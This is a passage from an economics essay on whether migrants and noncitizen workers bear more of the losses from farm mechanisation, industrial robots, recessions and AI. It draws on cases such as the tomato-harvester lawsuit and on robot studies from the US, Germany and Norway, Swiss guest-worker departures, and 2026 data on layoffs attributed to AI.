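A bracero who went on strike could lose his job and have to return to Mexico, and federal labour law gave farm workers no protected right to organize. Dockworkers have more legal rights than braceros did. They are also a small group with enormous bargaining power, because shipping companies cannot easily unload thousands of containers elsewhere. Citizens who test software can vote too, but they have almost none of that bargaining power. The vote probably helped the dockworkers by making politicians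 reluctant to end their strike, but they would have won much less if they had not also been able to hold up cargo.

### The tomato harvester in court

Tomato pickers had neither a strong union nor control of a bottleneck. Researchers at the University of California, a public university, had developed the mechanical harvester and a tomato tough enough for it, and growers adopted the machine after the braceros left. In 1965 machine harvesting cost about $10 a ton, compared with $17 by hand.

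Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, calculated whether the gains were large enough to cover the pickers' losses. Economists call this a compensation test. Suppose a machine saves growers and shoppers $10 million and costs pickers $4 million in wages. The machine passes the test even if the winners never pay the pickers anything, because they could repay them in full and still be $6 million better off.

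Schmitz and Seckler estimated that the harvester earned a gross return of around 1,000% on the money spent developing it, and society would still have gained substantially after compensating displaced workers for their lost wages. The pickers received nothing because, according to Schmitz and Seckler, they were unorganized, so nobody demanded compensation for them. This is the most direct evidence that displaced workers went uncompensated because they lacked a voice rather than because there was too little money, though a single case cannot show that a demand would have succeeded.

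The United Farm Workers later took the displaced workers' case to the university's governing board, the regents, according to the union's account in The Nation's *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*. The union said that it did not oppose mechanization and that the university had done half of its job well. According to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*, the union also asked state legislators to suspend research that eliminated jobs until the state had studied the effects and arranged compensation. A university vice-president admitted to the legislators that none of its 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the effects of its research.

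In 1979 California Rural Legal Assistance, a legal aid organization, sued the university on behalf of a group of farm workers and an organization for small farmers. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reported the plaintiffs' claim that the harvester had put 18,000 farm workers out of a job and driven 3,500 growers out of business, because each machine cost $175,000. The plaintiffs' job figure does not account for new work elsewhere. California's tomato acreage roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977, which created jobs in planting, transport and canning, though not necessarily for the same people.

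Most of the claims failed before trial, including one that regents had held interests in companies that benefited from the research. The surviving claim relied on the Hatch Act of 1887, which funds agricultural research at public universities. In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh ruled for the plaintiffs. He gave the university 90 days to plan how to revise its $116 million-a-year research programme and told it to report on its progress for five years.

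The university appealed and won. The California Court of Appeal held in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989) that the Hatch Act did not require the university to check whom its research helped. The court noted that the Act does not contain the phrase "small family farmer" and that the trial judge had never found that the federally funded research harmed anyone. Federal money made up only 3% of the research station's budget.

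A final victory would still have left the pickers a low priority. Marsh ordered the university to give primary consideration to small family farmers, who owned land. Farm workers would have gained mainly from his view that research should also help to maintain employment, and the order included no payments to displaced pickers.

The lawsuit may have changed research anyway. The agricultural economist Philip Martin told CapRadio that young engineers and plant scientists soon realized that work on labour-saving machines would not help their careers. If he is right, the farm workers influenced what was invented by making such work controversial, even though they lost in court. But undocumented migration also grew in the 1970s and 1980s, and San's results on patents suggest that plentiful labour would have reduced interest in new harvesters even without the lawsuit.

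Farm workers would find it harder to bring such a case today because, since 1996, Congress has barred federally funded legal aid organizations from filing class actions or representing most undocumented people.

### What it costs to dismiss someone on a visa

An H-1B holder can start a new job as soon as another employer files a petition for her, so she has some power to quit. After a layoff, however, she has only 60 days to find that employer, or less if her authorized stay ends sooner. The citizen in the example of the two software testers took 16 weeks, or 112 days, to find work. A visa holder who needed as long would run out of time about halfway through her search, even if the government drops its plan to abolish the 60-day period.

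She would also have to pay for the search herself. Federal law allows states to pay unemployment insurance on a noncitizen's past earnings only if she had permission to do the work. Claimants must also be available for a new job, and H-1B holders usually fail this condition because they cannot accept an offer until an employer petitions for them. Their old employers still pay unemployment tax on their wages. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on retraining, covers permanent residents, refugees and other immigrants with permission to work, but its wording does not clearly cover temporary visa holders.

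| Status in the United States, 2026 | Unemployment insurance | Federally funded retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent residents and refugees | Yes, on the same terms as citizens | Yes |
| People with a general work permit, such as many asylum applicants | Usually, while the permit is valid | Usually, while the permit is valid |
| H-1B and H-2B workers | Rarely | Rarely |
| H-2A farm workers | No | Rarely |
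| Undocumented workers | No | No |

These rules matter a great deal to the worker, but they do much less to make her cheaper to replace. Most American employers can dismiss citizens at will, without severance pay. The main difference is that states raise an employer's unemployment tax when its former workers claim benefits. The citizen in the example drew $8,000 in benefits. If the tax later recovered half of that, dismissing him would cost the insurer $4,000 that it would not pay for the visa holder. But an employer that dismisses an H-1B worker early must offer to pay her fare home, and it loses whatever it spent on sponsoring her.

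Each tester earned $104,000 a year, so a net difference of a few thousand dollars could affect the choice between two otherwise identical employees, but it is far too small to outweigh a large gap in pay. In the packing example, the migrants were dismissed first only when the extra cost of dismissing citizens exceeded nearly a quarter of their wages every year. American law rarely creates a difference that big, though union contracts and the stronger job protection in some European countries might.

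Farm guest workers even have one protection that most citizens lack. An H-2A contract must guarantee at least three-quarters of the promised hours, so a grower who installs a robot mid-season still owes most of the pay. But because the contract is temporary, the grower doesn't have to dismiss the workers and can just not invite them back the next year. This may weaken their position more than any difference in severance pay.

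### Voters who received little

American factory workers could vote, but this did not reliably bring them compensation when they lost their jobs. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but the government approved no workers for it until 1969. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and the programme eventually offered retraining, income support during training, and a supplement for older workers who took lower-paid jobs. It never covered people who lost their jobs to machines alone.

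Trade Adjustment Assistance did help some of the workers who got in, but most displaced workers never received it. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict investigators, and estimated that the programme raised recipients' total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied places that faced growing competition from Chinese imports. For every $1,000 of additional imports per worker, households' yearly earnings fell by about $550 per adult. Total government transfers rose by $58 per resident, and only 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance.

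The Department of Labor has been unable to approve new groups of workers since a termination clause took effect on 1 July 2022, though people it had already approved could keep their benefits. Supporters in Congress have tried and failed to revive the programme, so an American who loses a job to imports in 2026 has only the same general help as other unemployed people.

Many of these workers lived in states that decided presidential elections, which makes their treatment hard to reconcile with the Swedish results. One difference is that a Swedish municipality could raise its own tax and spend the money on schools, which everyone could see. Displaced factory workers were a small minority who needed help for years, and politicians could offer them tariffs instead of long-term help. A group's votes give politicians a reason to do something for it, but politicians still choose what form that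 takes.

### Influence without a vote

People who cannot vote in the country where they work sometimes gain influence in other ways. In 1990 janitors in Los Angeles, many of them undocumented immigrants from Central America, won a union contract after a strike in which police beat demonstrators. Their employers could not move the work abroad or automate it.

Courts offer less protection than they appear to. American labour law protects undocumented workers who organize, but in *Hoffman Plastic Compounds v. NLRB* (2002) the Supreme Court ruled that an undocumented worker fired illegally for union activity could not claim back pay. The ruling reduced the penalty for firing the workers who were already most afraid to complain.

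Migrants' home governments can also bargain for them. Mexico refused to send braceros to Texas until 1947 because of discrimination there, but Texas growers hired undocumented Mexicans instead. A foreign government has leverage only while employers need its citizens and cannot hire them any other way, and a good machine removes that need. Employers' lobbying on migrants' behalf also depends on that need.

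These substitutes for the vote are therefore most useful when an employer threatens to cut migrants' pay and least useful when it no longer needs their labour. This gives premise 2 some support, though it applies to citizens as well, since a strike by anyone whose work a machine can already do does the employer very little harm.

### How much the vote adds

State grants in the former literacy-test states averaged $763 per person a year, in 2009 dollars, at the end of the period that Cascio and Washington studied. If the new Black voters caused a 12.4% increase, they accounted for about $84 of that. A family of four would gain roughly $3,400 over ten years, mostly through better-funded schools. By comparison, the citizen tester collected $8,000 in unemployment benefits in 16 weeks. For someone who has just lost a job, eligibility for existing programmes is worth more than the extra spending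 that a newly enfranchised group can expect to win.

Permanent residents cannot vote in state or federal elections, yet after a layoff their position is much closer to a citizen's than to an H-1B holder's. Premise 2 is therefore best supported as a claim about secure residence and access to benefits. The evidence that workers without a vote are easier to replace is much weaker, because little of it compares people in the same job who can and cannot vote.

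Legislators decide which benefits noncitizens can have, and noncitizens cannot vote them out for taking those benefits away. In 1996 Congress made most new permanent residents wait five years for several kinds of federal support. In 2025 it excluded many refugees and people with asylum who did not yet have a green card from food assistance. It also excluded them from most Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, starting in October 2026. Permanent residents can still get unemployment insurance, but they cannot vote to defend it.

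## How losses from robots and recessions fell on migrants and natives

Industrial robots allow a comparison of how the same machine affected migrants and natives, because employers installed them where both groups worked. The tomato and cotton cases don't allow this, since the braceros had gone before most of California's tomato harvesters arrived, and the Black cotton pickers of the South were citizens. Premise 3 holds that displaced workers without political voice cannot pass their losses on. If so, migrants should have lost more than natives when robots were installed, and displaced migrants should not have pushed down natives' pay.

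### Robots in American labour markets

In the United States, robots reduced employment more among immigrants than among natives. Javed (2023), in *Robots, Natives and Immigrants in US local labor markets*, found that from 1990 to 2014, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of natives with a job by 0.38 percentage points and the share of immigrants with a job by 0.67 points, about 1.76 times as much.

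Natives still lost more jobs in total because there were more of them. In an area with 10,000 working-age natives and 1,000 working-age immigrants, these estimates imply that about 38 natives and 7 immigrants would be out of work. Immigrants would be 9% of the working-age population and 15% of those who lost jobs, so job losses would be concentrated on immigrants by the standard set for the argument.

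Javed attributes the gap to immigrants doing more of the tasks that robots take over. On this account, a native welder is as exposed as an immigrant welder, and political voice does not contribute to the gap.

*Automation and Local Labour Markets* (Chopra and Mukherji, 2025) also considers migration. It uses a shift-share design to compare 722 local areas between 1990 and 2015, predicting American robot purchases from those in five European countries. The table gives its estimates for people with no more than a high-school education. The average area gained roughly one robot per 1,000 workers in a decade.

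| Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers on ten-year growth, in percentage points | Immigrants | Natives |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age population | −5.5 | −1.0 |
| Employment | −6.5 | −1.3 |
| Average wage | −2.7 | −1.1 |

Immigrant employment fell five times as much as native employment, mostly because fewer immigrants lived in the affected areas. The number of immigrants there fell almost as much as the number of immigrant jobs. Among those who remained, the share with a job fell by only about 1%, compared with 0.3% for natives, and both estimates are imprecise.

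In areas with more robots, the number of low-skilled immigrants fell relative to areas with fewer robots. The number was growing quickly in most of the country, and robots slowed that growth. Fewer immigrants moved in from other parts of the United States and more moved out to them, which together explain 61% of the effect on population. The estimated effect on arrivals from abroad was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the census data do not record people who left the country.

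The results by length of stay fit poorly with the four-premise argument. Immigrants who had lived in the United States for more than two decades were affected most, with population growth 10.5 points lower and employment growth 6.9 points lower. Neither measure changed significantly for recent arrivals. Many of the long-settled immigrants would have been citizens or permanent residents, while recent arrivals are more likely to lack secure residence. Chopra and Mukherji count naturalized citizens as immigrants, so their results cover everyone born abroad, not only those without a vote.

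The difference in tasks may not be the whole explanation either. Immigrants lost ground relative to natives even within most combinations of industry and type of task, which a different mix of jobs across these categories cannot explain. But the categories are so broad that "manual work in manufacturing" covers both a packer and a machine repairer, and a robot may replace only one of them.

An earlier paper, *Automation and Immigrants* (Bhaskar, Chopra and Mukherji, 2023), reported that robots reduced the employment and wages of foreign-born and native-born workers by the same amount, and that immigrants' mobility did not protect natives. It is very probably a draft of the same study, since it shares two authors, a research design and a web address with the later versions, so it should not count as separate evidence for equal losses.

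The most visible change between the drafts is that the later ones separate workers by education. This matters because low-skilled immigrants respond strongly to robots, while the population response of all immigrants together is statistically insignificant. In an earlier version of *Automation and Local Labour Markets*, Chopra and Mukherji (2024) suggested that robots also hurt highly skilled workers, who then bought fewer services from immigrants. The 2025 version puts more weight on immigrants' concentration in routine and manual jobs and on competition from newcomers. Both versions find that low-skilled immigrants move more than natives, so this finding seems more reliable than any explanation for it.

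### Robots and AI in Germany

Migrants in Germany seem to have stayed where they were and earned less. In *Technological Change and Immigration*, Giesing and Rude (2022) used social security records to compare about 400 counties, and analysed robots and AI separately.

The robot analysis covers 2005 to 2019 and predicts German robot adoption from installations in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In counties with more robots, migrants' wages fell relative to natives' wages at every skill level. Giesing and Rude conclude that robots lowered migrants' pay and raised natives' pay. The gap between the two groups is clear, but the gain for natives is less certain because, in the estimates that use the Asian data, it is statistically significant only for middle-skilled workers.

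Robots had no detectable effect on unemployment or on the number of migrants entering or leaving a county. Wages changed significantly in manufacturing and services combined, but not in either one alone. Giesing and Rude think workers moving between industries could explain this difference, which also leaves some doubt about what drives the overall result.

Their AI analysis covers 2014 to 2019, before language models reached most offices. It measures AI-related skills as a share of all the skills employers asked for in online job advertisements, which was only about 0.1% in 2020. This tracks firms hiring people to build or run AI systems and doesn't measure whether AI took over anyone's work.

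Giesing and Rude report that AI lowered migrants' wages and raised natives', but their coefficients suggest that migrants' wages also rose, though by less. When the AI share in advertisements is 0.1 percentage points higher, low-skilled natives earn about €85 more a day. The estimate for low-skilled migrants is €62 lower, which is still a gain of €23. Migrants in the other two skill groups also gain less than natives do. The unemployment results are inconsistent too, since migrants' unemployment rises with AI demand in each skill group but falls when the three are pooled.

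A few AI vacancies can hardly raise a cleaner's pay by €85 a day. A more likely explanation is that firms that want AI skills are in prosperous cities, where most people earn more. The study also finds that more migrants arrive in these places, and newcomers often start on low pay, so the average migrant could fall further behind the average native even if no individual migrant earns less. These results are weak evidence about AI displacement, but the robot results give premise 3 some support.

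### Robots and new migrants in Norway

In Norway, workers with full political rights bore a loss caused partly by robots and partly by migration. When eight Central and Eastern European countries joined the European Union in 2004, their citizens gained much easier access to Norwegian jobs, and many went into construction. By 2017 they held 22% of jobs in the parts of the industry that required no licence, but only 7% in the parts that required Norwegian credentials.

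*Intersecting Shocks* (Bennett and Johnsen, 2025) studies how robots and immigration interact. It follows about 92,000 men who worked in construction in 2000 and compares their earnings in 2015. Construction used few robots, but men who lost factory jobs to robots could compete for building work. In areas with more robots, construction workers' earnings fell almost as much as factory workers'.

| Construction workers | Effect on earnings of one more robot per 1,000 workers |
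|---|---|
| Licensed trades, with few new migrants | −1.0% (not significant) |
| Unlicensed trades, with many new migrants | −3.6% |

The two groups had similar training, and their earnings responded to robots in the same way before 2004, diverging only after the migrants arrived. Immigration without robots had no significant effect either, so the losses came from the combination of robots and immigration. A builder facing competition from migrants could normally have looked for factory work, but robots were reducing the number of factory jobs.

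The men mostly kept working, but for lower pay. Some moved from skilled manual jobs into shops and other services, which explains about 13% of the additional loss. Moves to lower-paying employers explain another 35%. The men's spouses did not earn more to make up the difference, and Norway's generous benefits replaced little of the lost earnings, although more of the men claimed disability insurance.

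These men could vote, organize and claim benefits whichever trade they were in. A rule that kept competitors out protected the licensed group. The sample includes only people who had a job in 2000, which leaves out the migrants who came after 2004, so the study does not show whether those migrants lost more or less than the Norwegians.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Country | Period | Method | Result |
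|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javed | United States | 1990–2014 | Comparison of local areas by robot exposure | Immigrants' employment rate falls 1.76 times as much as natives' |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | United States | Not given in the abstract | Shift-share, all education levels together | Equal losses; no protection for natives |
| Chopra and Mukherji | United States | 1990–2015 | Shift-share, separated by education | Low-skilled immigrants lose more and move away; natives' wages fall less |
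| Giesing and Rude, robots | Germany | 2005–2019 | Shift-share across counties | Migrants' wages fall relative to natives' |
| Giesing and Rude, AI | Germany | 2014–2019 | AI skills in job advertisements | Migrants' wages rise less than natives' |
| Bennett and Johnsen | Norway | 2000–2015 | Workers followed over time, in licensed and unlicensed trades | Robots and immigration together lower incumbents' earnings |

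The gap between immigrants and natives is about five to one in Chopra and Mukherji's study and less than two to one in Javed's, probably in part because the studies measure employment differently. Chopra and Mukherji's employment figure falls when an immigrant leaves for a job in another area. Javed measures jobs as a share of the people present, which removes most of the direct effect of such moves.

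The Norwegian study follows individuals wherever they go, so it comes closest to measuring what a displaced worker loses. However, the people it follows are not the ones premise 3 is about.

Low-skilled immigrants avoided the American areas where robots were spreading, while migrants were arriving in Norway in large numbers. Natives did better in the American case and worse in the Norwegian one, as one would expect if migrants and natives compete for the same jobs. So when migrants can stay and look for other work, natives bear part of the loss through lower pay. This counts against premise 3 for any migrant who is free to change jobs.

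Robots made places less attractive to low-skilled immigrants, but computers seem to have made them more attractive. According to a Lehigh University article, the economist Ahmed Rahman and colleagues found that areas with more computer use had more high-end and low-end jobs and fewer in between. Most of the migrants these areas attracted were unskilled.

### How leaving shifts the loss

The best-known evidence that migrants' departures protect natives comes from the Great Recession, which began in the United States at the end of 2007. *Immigrants Equilibrate Local Labor Markets* (Cadena and Kovak, 2016) compared cities hit hard by the recession with cities hit less. Low-skilled immigrants born in Mexico were much more likely than low-skilled natives to move in response. In cities with many Mexican-born residents, a local slump reduced natives' chances of having a job about half as much as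 elsewhere.

Suppose a slump lowers the share of natives with a job by 4 percentage points in a city with few Mexican-born residents. The same slump would lower it by about 2 points in a city with many. The slump destroys the same number of jobs in both cities, but fewer people are left to compete for the remaining jobs in the second.

Many Mexican-born workers were undocumented and could not claim unemployment insurance, so waiting for the local economy to recover would have been expensive. This may partly explain why they moved so readily. If so, natives benefited from migrants' lack of public support.

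The protection against robots was smaller. Chopra and Mukherji estimate that the change in low-skilled natives' wages over ten years due to robots is roughly

R × (−1.57 + 0.198 × s),

where *R* is the number of additional robots per 1,000 workers and *s* is the percentage of low-skilled immigrants in the area's population in 1990. At the average exposure of 0.9 robots, natives' wages fall by 1.32% where *s* is 0.5 and by 1.25% where it is 0.9. These are the 25th and 50th percentiles, so the typical area gained about 0.07 points of protection compared with an area that had few immigrants. Where *s* is 2.1, the 75th percentile, the fall is 1.04%, about a fifth smaller than at the 25th.

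Immigrants' mobility did not protect natives' jobs on average, although it seems to have helped older natives. In the same regression, native wages at zero robot exposure grew more slowly where immigrants were more numerous. The difference between areas at the 25th and 75th percentiles is about 0.28 points, almost exactly the size of the wage protection, so at average robot exposure natives in areas with more immigrants were no better off overall.

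Migrants leave after some kinds of shock but not others. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022) found in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* that robots caused a sizable fall in local populations in the United States, but competition from Chinese imports did not. A town that loses a factory to imports may therefore keep more of its jobless workers than one whose factory automates.

An invented example shows how leaving changes who bears the loss. A town loses 100 jobs that paid $30,000 a year, 60 held by natives and 40 by migrants. The next year, 35 similar jobs open up, and employers hire natives and migrants in proportion to the number of each looking for work.

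If everyone stays, 39 natives and 26 migrants remain without work. If 30 of the migrants leave at once, 20 find jobs in other American towns at $24,000, and 10 go back to a country where they earn $10,000. The remaining 70 people compete for the 35 jobs, so half of them find work. In the last case, all 40 migrants hold visas that end with their jobs, so each has to return home and earn $10,000.

| Loss over one year | Everyone stays | 30 migrants choose to leave | All 40 migrants must go home |
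|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | $1,170,000 | $900,000 | $750,000 |
| Migrants | $780,000 | $470,000 | $800,000 |
| Migrants' share of the total | 40% | 34% | 52% |
| Loss borne by people still in the town | $1,950,000 | $1,050,000 | $750,000 |

Natives gain whether migrants choose where to go or the law sends them all home. Migrants gain when they can choose, because a lower-paid job in another town is better than none. When the law sends them all home, the town's own figures look best, but migrants lose slightly more than if they had stayed and competed for work, and their share of the total loss rises well above the 40% of jobs they held.

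As with the software tester who lost her visa, a migrant's family and landlord bear part of the loss. If she returns home, workers there face a new competitor, as workers in other American towns do when migrants move there. Fewer than 35 jobs might open up in the town she leaves, because it loses customers. Chopra and Mukherji think this effect is smaller when immigrants leave than when natives do, because immigrants send much of their pay abroad and spend less locally.

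The gap between 34% and 52% is the reason premise 3 is most plausible for workers who have to leave the country.

### Guest workers after 1973

Switzerland came close to the last column of the table in the mid-1970s. By then its industry relied on foreign labour more than any other country's, according to *Future Structural Changes in the Industry of Switzerland* (1979), a study for the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO. Many of these workers held seasonal or yearly permits, which the authorities could decline to renew. Then the oil crisis brought a recession, and a rising franc made Swiss exports more expensive.

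Swiss employment fell by roughly a tenth, one of the sharpest drops in any rich country, yet unemployment stayed below 1%. More than 200,000 foreign workers left during the recession and the years just after it, and UNIDO thought it politically unlikely that the government would let them return. The Swiss workforce was about three million, so if 200,000 of these people had stayed and found no work, the unemployment rate would have been about 6 percentage points higher.

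Machines did not cause this slump, but employers changed how they produced. UNIDO cites a Union Bank of Switzerland survey, which found that 84% of investment in the years up to 1977 aimed to cut costs rather than expand capacity. Firms also moved production abroad, which the study describes as a close substitute for bringing in foreign workers. So even after the recovery, there were fewer jobs for the former guest workers to return to.

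West Germany stopped recruiting guest workers from outside the European Community in November 1973. Unemployment rose from about 1% that year to nearly 5% in 1975. The number of foreigners with jobs fell by more than a quarter, from about 2.6 million in 1973 to about 1.9 million in 1976. But the foreign population remained close to four million. Workers who went home could no longer count on being let back in, so many stayed and brought their families over.

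| | Switzerland | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Change in foreign labour | More than 200,000 workers left the country | About 700,000 fewer foreigners in work |
| Foreign population | Fell | Stayed near 4 million |
| Unemployment in the mid-1970s | Below 1% | Nearly 5% at the peak |

The recession differed in depth between the two countries, so residence rules explain only part of the difference in unemployment. Still, guest workers in Germany who had the right to stay and draw benefits could recover some of their lost income from the insurance fund, while those in Switzerland whose permits had run out could not.

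Some observers at the time wondered whether governments could use guest workers to steady the labour market, hiring them in booms and sending them away in slumps. *Guest Workers as an Automatic Stabilizer of Cyclical Unemployment* (1978) examined both countries and concluded from the Swiss experience that this was not yet possible. Even if it had worked, the policy would have stabilized unemployment only in the host country, since workers sent home during a Swiss recession would still have been without work in Italy or Spain.

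Swiss unemployment no longer stays low in this way. *The labour market in Switzerland*, an economic survey, lists changes in the foreign workforce as one possible reason unemployment rose sharply after 1991. Since 2002, an agreement with the European Union has given most EU citizens who work in Switzerland a much more secure right to stay. In early 2016, after a strong franc had again led to many job losses, The Local reported that foreigners were less than 25% of the population but 48% of the registered unemployed.

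In both slumps, foreigners lost their jobs more often than the Swiss. In the 1970s many of them left Switzerland, but in 2016 many could stay and claim Swiss unemployment benefits. Their right to remain had changed more than their position in the labour market. Most of the foreigners in the 2016 figures still could not vote in national elections, so secure residence can shift part of the loss to the host country even when migrants cannot vote.

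### What happens to people after they leave

The largest gap in this evidence is what displaced migrants earn after they return home. The American census and the German and Norwegian registers stop recording people who leave the country. Chopra and Mukherji can estimate moves within the United States but not departures from it. They think return migration was unlikely to be the main response to robots, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial role.

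Whether premise 3 is true could depend on the missing figure, which is how much migrants earn after returning home. In the invented town, natives lose $750,000 when all 40 migrants have to leave. Migrants held 40% of the lost jobs, and they bear more than 40% of the total loss only if they lose more than $500,000 between them, or $12,500 each. That would mean earning less than $17,500 a year after returning. They bear 52% of the loss if they earn $10,000 and 35% if they earn $20,000.

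A Mexican labourer would probably fall below that line, but a Polish builder might not. Prices also matter, because $10,000 in the home country may buy as much as $20,000 in the United States. Some migrants return with savings, or with skills that raise their pay. Others return in debt to the recruiters who found them the job, and may earn less than before they left.

Averages for returned migrants would not settle the question, because people with good prospects at home are more likely to go back by choice. A better test would compare two groups of migrants from the same country who lost similar jobs, one that had to leave and one that could stay. Researchers would need to link pay records in both countries and follow each person for several years. None of the studies of robots or recessions described here does this.

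## Whose jobs AI is taking, at home and abroad

Immigrants in the United States lost more employment to robots than natives did, probably in part because they did more of the tasks that robots could take over. Language models instead write, program, sort documents and answer customers, so they should first displace office workers, most of whom can vote. Whether AI can do the work of disenfranchised workers (Premise 4) depends on how many of them have desk jobs and how soon robots can do the work of the rest.

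### The losses so far

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a US labour force of roughly 170 million. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit. In June, the bank used its model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI.

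The reasons employers give for layoffs are an unreliable guide to AI's effect on jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks these reasons. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, a record, but for 1,265 in October. AI's real effect is very unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months. A few large announcements can dominate a month's figures, and executives may prefer to tell investors that cuts are due to AI rather than weak sales.

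Announced cuts for all reasons then rose by 71% in November, to 75,321. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) attributes the increase both to economic conditions and to companies reorganizing around automation and AI. Technology companies account for 26% of the cuts announced in 2026, and insurers had their worst month on record in November. Both industries employ mainly office staff. Even so, total cuts for the year are 41% lower than at the same point in 2025.

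Figures for the whole workforce show little effect of AI on employment. Researchers often rank occupations by *AI exposure*, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure how many jobs AI has eliminated. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Yale's Budget Lab found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment in its update of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). A year earlier, the lab had described the mix of occupations as broadly stable, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.

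Goldman's economists forecast that hiring and firing will both stay low through 2027 and that AI will displace more people in the years after that (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

Meanwhile, AI has created work in construction, where Goldman estimates that employment connected to data centres has risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. If noncitizens got 18% of the additional work, in line with their share of construction jobs, they gained about 57,000 jobs. If they suffered 9.4% of the layoffs attributed to AI, in line with their share of the workforce, they lost about 20,000. This comparison probably overstates their gains, because data centres need many licensed electricians, who are less likely to be noncitizens than roofers or labourers are. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished. Still, AI has quite possibly created more jobs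 for noncitizens in the United States so far than it has destroyed.

### Young workers who were never hired

The strongest evidence of displacement concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyse records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure and follow employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, whereas there would have been 110 if their employment had kept pace. The shortfall is

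(110 − 89) / 110 ≈ 19%.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%.

Employers caused the shortfall by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. The two software testers who lose their jobs on the same day are therefore less typical of AI displacement than a graduate who would have become a tester but never gets an interview.

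Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not as proof that AI is the cause, and some of the best objections come from their own checks. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have had other troubles, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed occupations is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. This adjustment could also remove part of AI's effect, since language models are particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The true effect may therefore lie between the two figures.

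The pandemic makes the decline harder to date. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, gaining about 13 points on the others, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the 2020 gain, so the net decline is about 17 points.

A more serious objection is that ADP's clients are not typical employers. In a national census survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The survey ends before the gap's most recent widening, but the difference is too large to apply the 19% figure to all young Americans.

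Other researchers disagree about whether there is any effect. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists studies that found falling employment or hiring among young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct decline after language models arrived. Lambert and Schindler, for example, found that the apparent effect of AI becomes much weaker after accounting for remote work, which makes juniors harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with the ADP records and still found a decline. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead.

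Job postings are a volatile measure. According to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was 40% in July 2026 and 29% in September. AI did not become less capable in those two months, so something other than its capability must also affect the gap.

### The Danish comparison

If AI is reducing junior hiring, the reduction should be largest at firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and customer support staff, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They used difference-in-differences to compare people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not.

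Two years after ChatGPT's release, the effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not.

This finding counts against blaming AI for the decline, but the comparison has weaknesses. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used them at work, so the comparison group was not free of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI, before they adopt it. A firm that doesn't use chatbots might also hire fewer juniors because it has lost customers to a rival that does. The Danish records end in December 2024, when few firms had AI agents that could complete long tasks alone. The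 study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did little harm to people who already had jobs, but much weaker evidence about the effects of the agents of 2026.

Neither study divides its main results by citizenship. Most people in their early twenties in the United States are citizens, so most of the missing jobs would have gone to people who can vote. A foreign graduate may still lose more from the same rejection. Foreign students at American universities usually start work on a temporary extension of their student status, which requires a job related to their degree and limits how long they can be unemployed. A citizen who cannot find a junior programming job can work in a shop while she keeps applying, but a foreign classmate in the same position generally has to leave the country. Her departure will not be recorded as a layoff because she was never hired.

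### Exposure by citizenship and status

No published table seems to break down AI exposure by citizenship or visa status. The Migration Policy Institute's *Navigating the Future of Work* comes closest, finding that 26% of immigrant-origin workers had jobs in declining occupations in 2018, compared with 29% of other workers. But "immigrant-origin" includes the American-born children of immigrants, and the forecast behind these figures predates language models.

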